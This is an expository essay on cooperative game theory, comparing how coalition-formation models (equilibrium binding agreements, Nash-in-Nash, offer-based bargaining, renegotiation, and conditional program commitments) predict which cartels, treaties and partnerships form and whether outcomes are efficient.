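Alpha and beta differ only if seeing the other side's choice helps. Suppose a coalition earns 1 if it matches the outsiders' choice of heads or tails, and 0 otherwise. If nobody can randomise, the coalition is worth 0 under alpha and 1 under beta. In the cartel, alpha and beta give the same value, because the outsiders can drive the price to zero by selling 1 unit between them, and the coalition then can't make a profit whatever it does.

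| Assumption | What one firm expects if it leaves | What two firms expect if they leave together | Stable divisions of the cartel's 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha or beta | 0 | 0 | All of them |
| Gamma | 1/16 | 1/9 | Those that give each firm at least 1/16 |
| Delta | 1/9 | 1/9 | None |

Under delta, three firms would each need 1/9, or 1/3 in total, but the cartel earns only 1/4. Under alpha and beta, even a division that gives one firm everything is stable, because the other two expect to earn nothing if they leave. Ray calls this absurd. Firms that flood the market also destroy their own profits, and they have no reason to do so once a firm has left.

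Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose 1944 book used the alpha approach, acknowledged that outsiders would naturally rather raise their own payoffs than lower someone else's. But they argued that a group can use the threat of losses to extract compensation, and that success in examples would justify the method. They also argued that side payments make every game effectively one of pure conflict over a fixed total. Ray replies that side payments are themselves part of a binding agreement, so we can't assume that a coalition that has broken off still exchanges them with the others.

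He suspects that von Neumann and Morgenstern had grown too attached to the device to give it up. They devote over 400 of the book's 740 pages to zero-sum games, where alpha is a sensible assumption because hurting the other side is the same as helping oneself.

We also can't defend alpha as merely cautious, because caution about one coalition makes us too confident about another. If we underestimate what a coalition's own members could gain by deserting it later, the coalition's threat to leave looks more credible than it is.

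Computer scientists face the same choice when they check which behaviour is stable in a system of software agents. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) first defines a version of the core in which a group leaves only if it would gain whatever the others did. It then considers a less pessimistic version that counts only credible responses, meaning those that leave the remaining agents no worse off than before.

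This standard rules out flooding the market, but it can also rule out every other response. If one firm leaves the cartel and sells 1/3, the other two can earn at most 1/9, less than the 1/6 they had before. No response is then credible, yet they must do something. Comparing their possible responses with each other would be more informative than comparing them with a position the two firms can no longer return to.

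### Equilibrium binding agreements

Gamma gives the right answer for three firms only because the break-up it assumes happens to be the one the firms would choose. In 1997, Ray and Vohra proposed a method, called equilibrium binding agreements, that derives the outsiders' response instead of assuming it.

The method starts with the structure in which everyone is alone, where the possible outcomes are the Nash equilibria, and then moves on to structures with larger coalitions. An agreement is stable if no group within a coalition can gain by breaking away, given that the group expects coalitions to keep splitting until they reach a stable structure. Coalitions can split but never merge, so when we examine a structure, we have already examined every structure it could break into.

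For three firms, the method confirms the forecast above. A pair facing a single firm splits up, so any firm or pair that leaves the full cartel should expect all three firms to end up alone. The cartel is therefore stable under any division that gives each firm at least 1/16, including an equal split.

The same method gives a different result for five firms. The table shows the structures that matter after one firm leaves.

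| Sizes of the coalitions | Profit of each coalition | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/4 | At least one firm gets 1/20 or less, and it leaves |
| 4 and 1 | 1/9 | Some pair within the four gets 1/18 or less, and leaves to earn 1/16 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1/16 | Nobody leaves |
| All separate | 1/36 | Nobody can leave |

The structure with two pairs is stable because if a firm deserted its partner, the other pair would split as well. That pair would get 1/25 in total if it stayed together and 2/36 if it separated. The deserter would then end up with 1/36, less than the 1/32 it gets as half of a pair.

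A firm that leaves the five-firm cartel can therefore expect 1/16, more than its equal share of 1/20. No other division helps, because giving all five firms 1/16 would take 5/16, and the cartel has only 1/4. Gamma wrongly predicts that the cartel survives, because it assumes that a deserter gets 1/36. Delta correctly predicts that the cartel fails, but it assumes that a deserter gets 1/9.

In the final structure, the five firms earn a total of 3/16, a quarter less than the 1/4 they would share in the full cartel. All five could gain by forming the full cartel again, but the theory excludes mergers between coalitions. That restriction is reasonable if a firm that leaves has committed itself never to return, but much less so if the firms can keep negotiating.

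### Nash-in-Nash

Equilibrium binding agreements often let a coalition divide its payoff in many ways. In their 2025 paper, Vohra and Ray narrow the possible divisions by requiring every coalition to use the coalitional Nash solution. They call the result Nash-in-Nash because coalitions play a Nash equilibrium against one another while each follows a version of Nash's bargaining rule internally.

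A coalition structure is viable if every coalition in it can find such a division. Vohra and Ray again work upwards from the structure in which everyone is alone. A group that leaves a coalition expects that, if the resulting structure isn't viable, coalitions will keep splitting only until they reach a viable structure. Vohra and Ray also assume that negotiations start with everyone in a single coalition, so they predict the viable structures that involve the least splitting.

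Their main example of inefficiency is a global public good. Three countries decide how much pollution to control, and each unit that any of them controls is worth 1 to each country. Controlling z units costs a country z³/(3a²), where a is higher for countries with more technical knowledge or larger populations. Suppose a is 1 for every country. A country acting alone controls pollution until the cost of another unit, z², reaches 1. A coalition of s countries also counts the benefit to its other members, so each member continues until z² reaches s.

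| Agreement | Units controlled by each signatory | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each non-signatory | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.667 | 8.000 |
| Two countries | 1.414 | 2.886 | 3.495 | 9.266 |
| All three | 1.732 | 3.464 | | 10.392 |

Here, unlike in the three-firm cartel, the two countries left behind do better by staying together (2.886) than by splitting up (2.667). A country that abandons the full agreement can therefore count on 3.495. The others could give one country that much to stay, but all three can make the same threat. Giving each of them 3.495 would take 10.485, and full cooperation produces only 10.392.

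So the full agreement is not viable, and the countries can sustain at most an agreement between two of them. They lose about 11 percent of the possible total, even though they know everything about each other, can sign any contract and can make unlimited payments within a coalition.

Gamma also gives the wrong answer here. Under gamma, each country would expect 2.667 after leaving, so the full agreement would look safe. Delta gives the right answer in this example but not for the three-firm cartel.

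The result also holds when the countries have different values of a. The three threats then add up to 3.495 times the sum of these values, while full cooperation produces only 3.464 times that sum. Changing the bargaining weights makes no difference, because no division of the total can satisfy all three countries. Inequality does affect how a pair shares its gains. With equal bargaining weights, two partners split their payoff equally unless one's value of a is more than about 4.8 times the other's. The partner with the lower value would then rather leave than accept an equal split, because it could still benefit from the large amount that the other would control alone.

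But the shortfall is less than 1 percent, and it depends on how quickly costs rise. If controlling z units cost z²/2 instead, a country would get 4.5 whether it stayed in an equal three-way agreement or left the other two to cooperate, so the full agreement would just survive. The shortfall is much larger in the public-good game, where the three agents would need 1.2 each, or 3.6 in total, and have only 2.4 to share.

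Vohra and Ray conclude more generally from the comparison with the cartel that an inefficient outcome can last only if it is not too inefficient. Cooperation in the three-firm cartel would collapse completely if one firm left, which deters firms from leaving. Leaving the environmental agreement is attractive because the other two countries would continue to cooperate, limiting the damage.

### When the smaller coalition holds

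Small differences in firms' costs can be enough to make a partial cartel last. In another of Vohra and Ray's examples, the price is 23 minus total output, and the three firms have costs of 1, 3 and 5 per unit. Any two of them now gain by forming a cartel, partly because the lower-cost firm can produce everything and pay the other to stop. For instance, the firms with costs of 3 and 5 earn 36 together, compared with a total of 34 (25 and 9) if all three firms act separately.

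A firm that leaves the full cartel can therefore expect the other two to stay together. The firms would earn 64, 36 and 21.78 by leaving, in order of cost, which adds up to 121.78. The full cartel earns 121, so it isn't viable.

If the price is 10 minus total output and the firms' costs are 2, 3 and 4, partial cartels still hold together, but the firms can earn only 9, 4 and 1.78 respectively by leaving the full cartel. The full cartel earns 16, enough to cover all three amounts. With equal bargaining weights, the firms receive 9, 4 and 3, so the first two get only what they could earn by leaving.

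In these examples, the outsider benefits from the others' agreement. Vohra and Ray also consider a research race in which the agreement harms the outsider. Three identical firms compete for a prize worth 1, and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total research. Firms that work together can do the same research much more cheaply.

Suppose two partners can sustain a given pace of research at a sixteenth of one firm's cost, and the firms are very patient. By Vohra and Ray's formulas, each firm gets 0.22 if all three compete separately. If two work together, they get 0.36 each and the third gets only 0.12. If all three work together, they can get almost the whole prize, because without rivals they can work slowly and spend very little.

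No firm wants to be left out, so the serious threats to the full group come from pairs. A pair can offer its members 0.36 each, more than an equal third. The full group stays together by paying two firms 0.36 each and the other 0.28, even though the three are identical.

As in the surplus game, the result depends on the rule that partners share equally, because an unequal offer could tempt one of the better-paid firms to leave with the firm that gets 0.28. The theory of equilibrium binding agreements has no such rule, so under it the full group would break up. The two theories give the same result in the environmental example, where the threats come from single countries that have nobody to share with.

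### Is there a general theory?

In *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics* (2016), Maskin calls the formation of several coalitions perhaps the most important open problem in cooperative theory. Researchers have extended the Shapley value and other solutions to partition functions, but Maskin objects that these extensions assume everyone joins one coalition, when in reality we usually see several smaller ones.

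Maskin's example is another game with a public good. Players 1 and 2 can produce 12 together, players 1 and 3 can produce 13, players 2 and 3 can produce 14, and all three can produce 24. A player alone produces nothing but gets 9 if the other two cooperate. Suppose the players arrive at the negotiations in numerical order, and each can try to recruit those who come later.

If player 2 turns down player 1, the two compete to recruit player 3. Player 1 will bid up to 4, because it would produce 13 with player 3 and would get 9 if it lost. By the same reasoning, player 2 will bid up to 5. Player 2 therefore wins with a bid of 4 and keeps 10 of the 14 it produces with player 3.

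To form the full coalition, player 1 would have to match that 10 and then pay 9 to player 3, who could free ride once the other two had formed a coalition. That would leave player 1 with 5, so player 1 does better by recruiting nobody and collecting 9 while players 2 and 3 cooperate. The players end up with 23 in total instead of 24, and Maskin reports a similar result for every other order of arrival.

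Maskin writes that cooperative theory does not allow for such an outcome, but equilibrium binding agreements do. If one player in this game leaves the full coalition, the other two stay together because they would produce nothing apart, and the player who left gets 9. To keep all three players, the full coalition would have to give each at least 9, or 27 in total, but it has only 24. Equilibrium binding agreements therefore lead to a pair and a free rider, as Maskin predicts.

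But it doesn't predict which pair will form, and the theories give different payoffs. Players 2 and 3 get 10 and 4 in Maskin's negotiation, but Nash-in-Nash with equal weights would give them 7 each. Maskin's criticism is fair if it means that no single theory determines both the coalitions and the payoffs without a further assumption about how the players bargain.

In *The strategy of conflict and cooperation*, Ismail (2018) proposes a more general framework called cooperative extensive form games. An extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what can follow. Ismail lets players form coalitions as they move through the tree, so a group might start to cooperate only after someone else has acted. Ordinary non-cooperative games are a special case in which no coalitions can form.

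Ismail's solution, the cooperative equilibrium system, requires that no individual or group has a credible way to gain by deviating. It drops the Nash equilibrium assumption that everyone else's strategy stays fixed when someone deviates. In an earlier version of the paper, Ismail also claims that the solution always exists, which is not true of older concepts that test for group deviations.

However, the framework needs more information than a partition function. In that earlier version, Ismail gives each possible coalition its own utility function, which guides its members' choices once they have joined. In one example, a coalition's utility depends only on its worst-off member's. This settles what the coalition will do, but it assumes the compromise between members that a bargaining theory would try to explain. We also have to specify the order of moves, which determines which player free-rides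 in Maskin's game.

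## Do the order and permanence of agreements decide who joins?

The order of moves can matter even when agreements don't affect outsiders, as in the surplus game. The agreement the agents sign in that game depends on who makes the offers, what happens when someone refuses one, and whether the agents can reopen a signed deal.

### Bargaining by offers

In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993), one agent proposes a coalition that includes itself and a division of that coalition's worth. The other members reply one at a time. If they all accept, the coalition's members leave with their payoffs and the remaining agents continue bargaining. If someone refuses, a period passes and the first agent to refuse makes the next offer. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, which is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when agents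 are patient.

Rubinstein solved the two-agent version in 1982. Suppose two agents divide a total of 1, and whoever proposes keeps x. The other agent could refuse, propose in the next period and keep x then, which is worth δx now, so the proposer has to offer it δx. That leaves x = 1 − δx, or x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the other agent gets 0.474. As δ approaches 1, both shares approach a half.

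Only one division is possible between two agents if each agent's plan must be its best choice at every point the bargaining could reach, which rules out empty threats. With three or more agents, many divisions become possible because the agents can reward and punish one another for earlier offers. Most of the literature therefore studies stationary strategies, which depend only on who is still bargaining, which coalitions have already formed and what is on offer. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, concede that there is no logically convincing way to rule out nonstationary equilibria. The results below are for stationary strategies unless I say otherwise.

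### Who joins when agreements are irrevocable?

Let x again be what a proposer gets, this time in the surplus game. Anyone who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer, so the proposer must offer each partner δx. A proposer who forms a pair keeps *a* − δx, and one who includes everybody keeps 1 − 2δx. Adding the third agent increases the surplus by 1 − *a*, but the proposer must give that agent δx.

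If the agents form pairs, then x = *a*/(1 + δ), which is close to *a*/2 for patient agents. At *a* = 0.8, the proposer and its partner each get about 0.4. The third agent would add only 0.2 but would also want about 0.4, so including it would leave the proposer with about 0.2. A pair therefore forms, the third agent gets nothing, and the agents permanently lose the remaining 0.2.

At *a* = 0.6, the third agent adds 0.4. If everyone joins, the proposer keeps x = 1/(1 + 2δ), or about 1/3, and the third agent also gets about 1/3, which is less than it adds. A proposer who left it out would keep only 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267, so all three join and share equally.

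Everyone joins when *a* is at most 2/3, and pairs form when it is higher. If pairs are forming, a third agent must be offered *a*/2 to join, which is more than the 1 − *a* it adds when *a* > 2/3. If everyone is joining, a third agent must be offered 1/3, which is no more than it adds when *a* ≤ 2/3. The core is also empty above 2/3. Impatience raises the threshold to (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), because agents accept less to avoid waiting. At *a* = 0.8, all three would join if δ were below 1/3.

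When agents differ, full cooperation can fail even if the core is not empty. Ray and Vohra prove that if patient agents form the grand coalition immediately, whoever proposes first, then no smaller coalition can be worth more per member. In the earlier game, only agents 1 and 2 together (worth 0.8) and all three together (worth 1) can produce anything. The core includes the division 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the pair is worth 0.4 per member and the grand coalition only 0.333, so patient agents will not form the grand coalition immediately under every choice of first proposer.

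If agent 3 proposes first, it needs both of the others, so it offers them about 0.4 each and keeps 0.2. If agent 1 or agent 2 proposes first, it leaves agent 3 out. With δ = 0.99, agent 3 would refuse anything below 0.202, because it could get that much by waiting to make its own offer. That is 0.002 more than the 0.2 agent 3 would add, so the 0.2 is lost.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that when a stationary equilibrium is efficient, the payoffs approach a point in the core as the agents become patient. They also show that an efficient equilibrium exists for patient agents in strictly convex games, where an agent always adds more to a larger coalition. The 2013 reprint of *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* identifies the limit of the payoffs in these games as Dutta and Ray's egalitarian allocation.

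Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, traces the waste to the gap between what a new member adds and how much of that the proposer can keep. If only one agent could ever make offers, the others would accept next to nothing, and that agent would form the grand coalition because it would keep the whole gain. Ray and Vohra explore intermediate cases in which a ringleader picks a coalition, divides a fraction k of its worth equally among all the members, including itself, and keeps the rest. At *a* = 0.8, the ringleader picks everyone only if k is at most 3/4. When k is exactly 3/4, the ringleader gets 0.5 from either a pair or the grand coalition, and the other two agents get 0.25 each if both are included. With equal division (k = 1), the ringleader would choose a pair.

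Letting the refuser propose next can also cause delay. In one of Ray's examples, agents 2, 3 and 4 are strong and agent 1 is weak. Two strong agents are worth 100 together, a strong agent and agent 1 are worth 50, and no other coalition is worth anything. A strong agent expects about 50 from pairing with another strong one, so agent 1 would have to give up nearly everything for a strong agent to accept its offer. Agent 1 does better by making an offer that is sure to be refused, waiting for two strong agents to pair up, and then splitting 50 with the one left over. Ray does not take this delay very seriously, since it would disappear if agent 1 could simply pass its turn to someone else.

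### What if chance picks the proposer?

Okada (1996), in *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*, removed the refuser's right to make the next offer. Instead, the proposer is chosen at random in every round, and each agent has the same chance.

If pairs always form in the surplus game, each agent expects a third of *a* before the draw. A patient agent will therefore accept about *a*/3, and the proposer keeps 2*a*/3. At *a* = 0.8, the proposer gets 0.533, its partner gets 0.267, and the third agent gets nothing. The third agent would accept a smaller share than before, but the proposer would still have to give it 0.267, and including it would add only 0.2 to the surplus.

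The proposer could instead suggest 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, which would be better for all three. *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (Okada, 2000) explains why such offers fail, with an example in which each pair is worth 0.9. The third agent would refuse 0.17 because it expects 0.267 from a new round. The proposer would then lose its turn, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.533 to 0.267.

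Choosing the next proposer at random changes the outcome most when *a* is between 2/3 and 3/4. If pairs always formed, the proposer would have to give a third agent *a*/3, which is less than that agent adds. If all three always joined, the proposer would have to give it 1/3, which is more than it adds. The proposer therefore sometimes invites everyone and sometimes only one partner. At *a* = 0.7, it invites everyone two-thirds of the time, and the agents produce 0.9 on average. If the agent that refuses proposes next instead, the agents always form a pair and produce 0.7.

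At or below 2/3, the choice of rule hardly matters. *Coalitional Bargaining Games with Random Proposers* proves that in symmetric games with a non-empty core, everyone joins in the only symmetric stationary equilibrium, however impatient the agents are. Delay is not a problem either, since nobody can influence the next draw by provoking a refusal.

Kawamori's *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers* (2006) treats the two proposer rules as opposite extremes of one model, in which the chance of proposing next depends on who refused. The loss at *a* = 0.8 isn't limited to either extreme. Ray and Vohra report that the agents form a pair whenever the refuser has more than a one-in-four chance of proposing next.

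### What if the agents can reopen a deal?

When *a* = 0.8, a pair leaves 0.2 unused, and that amount is still available after the pair signs. If agreements are renegotiable, all three agents can replace the pair's contract with one that includes everyone, provided that both members of the pair consent.

*A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* (Gomes, 1999) models coalition formation as trade in assets. Each of three agents owns one asset and can sell it for cash, a random draw picks the proposer, and bargaining continues until no gains remain. After one agent buys another's asset, the two remaining owners split any further gain equally. In the surplus game at *a* = 0.8, the owner of two assets then ends up with 0.9 and the outsider with 0.1.

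The outsider accepts so little because it can no longer offer either of the others a rival deal, as it could before the sale. It can only deal with the agent that now owns both assets or remain alone. A binding first agreement therefore protects the pair from being undercut, which makes it safe to bring in the third agent.

The proposer has a strong reason to buy the other two agents' assets on unequal terms. All three agents have the same prospects before the draw and waste nothing, so each expects 1/3 of the total. If the proposer had to pay both of the others 1/3, it would keep only 1/3 itself. If it buys one asset for 1/3 and the other for 0.1, it keeps 0.567.

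Gomes's rules let the proposer do this in a single round. It offers 1/3 to one agent, and the other agent can't block that sale, so it sells for 0.1. If offers had to depend on everyone's acceptance, the proposer would need two rounds, and impatient agents could lose a lot while they waited.

The table gives the payoffs of patient agents under all three sets of rules. Each cell lists the payoffs of the proposer, its first partner and the remaining agent, in that order.

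| Worth of a pair | Irrevocable, refuser proposes next | Irrevocable, random proposer | Renegotiable, random proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.467, 0.333, 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.533, 0.267, 0 | 0.567, 0.333, 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 |

At *a* = 0.8, renegotiation recovers the lost 0.2. At *a* = 0.6, nothing was lost, so renegotiation only makes the division less equal. The new division is outside the core, since the two agents who get 0.333 and 0.2 could produce 0.6 together if one of them had not already sold its asset.

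Okada finds the same tendency with any number of agents. Successive renegotiations always lead to an efficient agreement, but agents form smaller coalitions first to create "vested interests" for themselves. He reports that Seidmann and Winter (1998) also found that the grand coalition eventually forms when the agent who refuses an offer makes the next one. In their model, it forms gradually if the core is empty, while in Okada's it may do so whether or not the core is empty. The first coalition doesn't need to produce anything. Lee gives the example of workers who form a union, which strengthens their position when they bargain over wages.

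### Leaving first when others will cooperate

Ray and Vohra extended bargaining by offers to games with externalities, such as the public-good game. An offer must now specify a division for every coalition structure that might result. Agreements are irrevocable, and an agent can form a coalition of one.

We can solve the public-good game by working out what would happen after each possible first move:

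| First coalition | What the remaining agents do | Payoff to each member of the first coalition |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | They form a pair and contribute | 1.2 |
| Two agents | The last agent doesn't contribute | 0.2 |
| Three agents | Nobody is left | 0.8 |

The first proposer leaves alone, with the same result as when agent 3 committed never to contribute. Moving first and leaving permanently is enough, so the proposer doesn't have to announce anything before the bargaining starts. In the three-firm cartel, the same method predicts full cooperation, as the theory of equilibrium binding agreements does.

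This method works for any symmetric game in which patient agents bargain without delay and the refuser proposes next. Each coalition in turn chooses the size that will give its members the most per head once everyone else has finished forming coalitions. Bloch (1996) studied the same question with a fixed rule for dividing each coalition's worth. In Ray and Vohra's model, the agents also negotiate the division. In symmetric games the division ends up nearly equal, so Bloch's use of a fixed rule makes little difference there.

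The agents may fail to cooperate even if each proposer can keep its coalition's entire worth. In an example by Ray and Vohra, six agents have the highest total worth, 8, when they form two groups of three, each worth 4. But once one group of three has formed, the next proposer prefers a pair, which is then worth 5 and reduces the first group's worth to 2. The first proposer foresees this and forms a pair instead. The next proposer also forms a pair, and the last two agents stay alone. Each pair is then worth 3 and each single agent 0.5, for a total of 7. Since proposers don't have to share anything with their partners, the loss comes entirely from the effect of one coalition on another.

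### Does free contracting guarantee efficiency?

Many economists would not expect these losses. In 1960, Ronald Coase argued that if everyone has all the relevant information and can write binding agreements at no cost, they will bargain to an efficient outcome. Bargaining power should then affect only who gets how much. Ray thinks this claim, the Coase theorem, has led economists to look for inefficiency only where information is missing or agreements don't bind.

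In the surplus game at *a* = 0.8, the three agents waste 0.2 even though they all have full information and any of them can sign with any other. This looks like a counterexample to Coase, but a defender could reply that irrevocability is itself a restriction on contracts, because the rules forbid the pair and the outsider from signing a new agreement that both want. I think this reply is fair, so renegotiable agreements are a better test.

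Without externalities, the claim mostly holds. An agent in an inefficient arrangement can propose an improvement without risk, because its current contract protects its payoff until it agrees to a change. The exceptions require rather contrived behaviour. Suppose four agents can earn 3 together, agents 1 and 2 can earn 1 as a pair, agents 3 and 4 can do the same, and no other coalition can earn anything. Once both pairs have formed, merging them would add 1. If everyone expects whoever refuses an offer to get that whole gain, every offer fails and the pairs can stay separate.

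Hyndman and Ray (2007) rule this out by assuming that an agent prefers others to be better off when its own payoff is unaffected. A proposer then makes the offer even if it expects a refusal, because someone will gain from what follows. According to Ray and Vohra, Hyndman and Ray prove that payoffs then eventually become efficient if there are finitely many possible arrangements and agents don't randomise. This holds even if strategies depend on the past. The theorem doesn't cover losses along the way, such as those from operating as a pair before the third agent joins.

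With externalities, renegotiation may still be enough to bring all the agents into one agreement. If agent 3 leaves in the public-good game, the other two can cancel their contract and give up 0.2 each until all three are ready to sign an agreement that gives them 0.8 each. Agent 3 can't leave that agreement without the others' consent.

If agreements instead expire after one period, agent 3 can leave again. Leaving would give it 1.2, then 0 while the others refuse to contribute, and then 0.8 again, instead of 0.8 every period. This is worthwhile only if δ is below 1/2. But in a similar game of Ray and Vohra's, three agents get 12 each if they all join together and 6 each if they all stay apart. If two join and the third free rides, the free rider gets 19 and the pair get 7 each. Leaving then yields 19 and 6 over two periods instead of 12 and 12, which is better for any δ below 1. Agreements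 keep forming and collapsing, and each agent averages 9.67.

### The failed partnership

Ray and Vohra also give an example in which renegotiable agreements leave everyone permanently worse off. The payoffs below are per period, and the three agents can't all join a single partnership.

| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Agents 1 and 2 are partners | 5 | 5 | 0 |
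| Agents 1 and 3 are partners | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Agents 2 and 3 are partners | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose agents 1 and 2 formed a partnership that has turned out badly. If they dissolved it, each of the three agents would get 6, which is more than any of them gets now. But agents 2 and 3 would then be free to become partners, and agent 1 would get nothing from then on. If agent 1 is patient, it therefore refuses to release agent 2. The partnership continues even though everyone knows the payoffs and agents 1 and 2 can cancel their contract whenever they both want to.

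The agents would never enter this partnership if they started out separate, so the inefficiency in this example may come from an unlucky starting point. Hyndman and Ray show that, under mild assumptions, every game with three agents has some starting point that leads to efficiency. They also find a game with four agents in which every stationary equilibrium is inefficient from every starting point.

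Agents 2 and 3 would together gain 15 per period by becoming partners, so they could solve agent 1's problem by paying it more than the 5 it would lose. But they would have to pay up front, and might not be able to raise such a large sum.

Payments can also cause the inefficiency they are meant to prevent. Ray and Vohra describe a game from Gomes and Jehiel (2005) in which all three agents do best if they stay separate. Any two of them can form a partnership that lowers their own payoffs a little and the third agent's a lot. Nobody would do this without payments, but when payments are allowed and the proposer is chosen at random, agents keep forming these partnerships so that the outsider will pay them to stop. The efficient arrangement never lasts, because a pair that has taken the money can form a partnership again.

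In both games, the agents lack a contract that binds everyone to stay separate. If agents 2 and 3 could promise agent 1 never to become partners, agent 1 would release agent 2 at once. Hyndman and Ray prove more generally that stationary bargaining eventually becomes efficient, even with externalities, if agreements are renegotiable and the grand coalition can always match or improve on the payoffs from any other arrangement. A contract that covers everyone can match those payoffs by requiring its signatories to act separately.

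So a defender of Coase can still blame the lack of a contract restricting which other contracts people may sign later. Ray and Vohra compare such a contract to the clauses that stop a departing executive from joining a rival firm. Those clauses usually expire, and agent 1 would need a long one. With δ = 0.9, agent 1 would have to get 6 instead of 5 for at least 18 periods to make up for getting nothing afterwards.

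## Can conditional commitments hold a large group together?

In the public-good game, the agent that leaves first gets 1.2 because the other two go on to contribute without it. They could take away this reward by committing in advance to contribute only if all three do. Whether that works depends on how they word the condition and on whether they can change it later.

### Unanimity and lower thresholds

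Suppose the three agents submit programs that can read one another, as in the two-agent case. A unanimity program contributes only if all three agents have submitted it. If all three submit it, each gets 0.8. If one agent submits something else, the other two contribute nothing and the deviator gets at most 0, so no agent gains by deviating.

A more lenient program contributes if at least one other agent has submitted it. Each agent also gets 0.8 when all three submit this program, but agent 3 now gains by refusing, because agents 1 and 2 still contribute.

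| When the program contributes | Payoff to each agent if all three submit it | Payoff to agents 1 and 2 if agent 3 refuses | Payoff to agent 3 if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if all three match | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| If at least two match | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always if three match, with probability 0.6 if two match | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The program in the last row shows that the punishment doesn't have to be total. Agents 1 and 2 only need to cut their contributions until refusing is worth less than 0.8.

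The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose each contribution still costs 1 and gives every agent 0.6, and a program contributes if at least t agents have submitted it, where t is 2 or more. While more than t agents take part, any one of them gains 0.4 by dropping out. Once exactly t remain, another departure would end all contributions, so nobody else leaves, and the contributing group has t members. Ten agents who require unanimity get 5 each, or 50 in total. If they require only eight, eight agents contribute and get 3.8 each, while the two free riders get 4.8 each, for a total of 40.

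But unanimity is fragile in a large group. If each of the ten programs has a 5 percent chance of failing by accident, all ten work only 60 percent of the time, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. A threshold of nine would be met 91 percent of the time.

The lower threshold doesn't encourage free riding in this case. An agent that refuses gains 0.4 if the other nine programs all work (probability 0.63), but loses 4.4 if exactly one of them fails (probability 0.30), because its own program would have been needed. Refusing therefore lowers its expected payoff unless the failure rate is below 1 percent.

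A graded program works even without accidents. If one of the ten agents refuses and the others contribute with probability 0.92, the refuser gets 4.97, slightly less than the 5 it would get by cooperating. The other nine still get about 4.05 each. In a large group, the gain from refusing is small compared with the benefits of cooperation, so a small cut in the others' contributions is enough to deter refusal.

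### Who has to commit first?

These programs work only if the agents submit them simultaneously and can't change them afterwards. Suppose agent 3 refuses and agents 1 and 2 can then submit new programs. They get nothing if they still require unanimity, but they can get 0.2 each by relaxing that condition. If agent 3 expects them to do this, it refuses and gets 1.2. It gets the same result if it can commit to refusing before the others submit their programs.

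Under the graded program, agents 1 and 2 would still gain by relaxing, but only 0.08 each instead of 0.2.

The same problem affects treaties that take effect only when everyone ratifies. In Vohra and Ray's pollution game, a country that left would get 2.667 if the treaty lapsed, less than the 3.464 it gets by staying. The other two would also get 2.667 each, but could get 2.886 each by signing a new treaty without it. So the unanimity requirement deters a country from leaving only if it believes the others will not sign a new treaty.

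*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) uses a unanimity condition with a less drastic fallback. In its model, firms choose between two technologies, and each becomes less beneficial when too many firms adopt it. Some firms propose that the group split between the technologies in the most profitable proportion and compensate members so that all earn the same. If anyone refuses, the proposers adopt the technology with the higher benefit. Prior commitments help most when the best outcome requires a mixture of the two technologies. The model assumes each firm follows a fixed strategy and more successful strategies spread, so it doesn't show whether the remaining firms would sign a smaller deal after a refusal.

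### Deviating in groups

So far, only one agent at a time has changed its program. That is enough to test for a Nash equilibrium, but agents who can make agreements can also change their programs together. Strong equilibrium, a stricter condition that Aumann proposed in 1959, requires that no group can switch programs together in a way that benefits every member.

Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider this too strict, because it requires an agreement to withstand even deviations that would not last. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker test for agents who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group has a profitable, self-enforcing deviation. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group among the deviators would want to make a further self-enforcing deviation.

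In the public-good game without commitments, everyone gets nothing if nobody contributes. This outcome is not a strong equilibrium, because all three agents could gain by contributing together. But it is coalition-proof, because no joint deviation is self-enforcing. Whether two or three agents agreed to contribute, each of them would gain 0.4 by withholding its contribution.

With unanimity programs, full contribution passes even the strong test. If two agents change their programs together, the third contributes nothing, and the best the two can do together is 0.2 each. All three together can't improve on 0.8 each, because 2.4 is the highest total in the game.

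Joint refusals are less of a threat here than individual ones. A contribution costs its owner 1 and returns 0.6 to each agent, so any two agents together receive 1.2. If the other agents keep contributing regardless, a single agent gains by withholding, but a group of two or more loses if all its members withhold.

In the majority game, by contrast, each of three agents submits a program that votes on how to divide a pie worth 1, and a division passes if it gets two votes. An equal split is a program equilibrium because the agents can all submit a program that votes for it if the texts match and otherwise joins the other loyal agent in taking the whole pie. An agent that deviates alone gets nothing. But any two agents can deviate together by submitting programs that give them half each instead of a third. The remaining agent's program can read theirs but can't block the division, because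 it has only one vote.

Because the core is empty, no other division is safe either, and the game has no strong program equilibrium. A division could pass the weaker test only if one member of the pair might later desert to agent 3, and the pair can prevent this by signing a binding contract with each other.

Conditional commitments can therefore solve free riding, where leaving is attractive because the others will go on cooperating, but not an empty core, where some group can always do better without the others' help. In the surplus game at *a* = 0.8, any two agents can secure 0.8 whatever program the third submits, so however the full 1 is divided, some pair can gain by deviating together.

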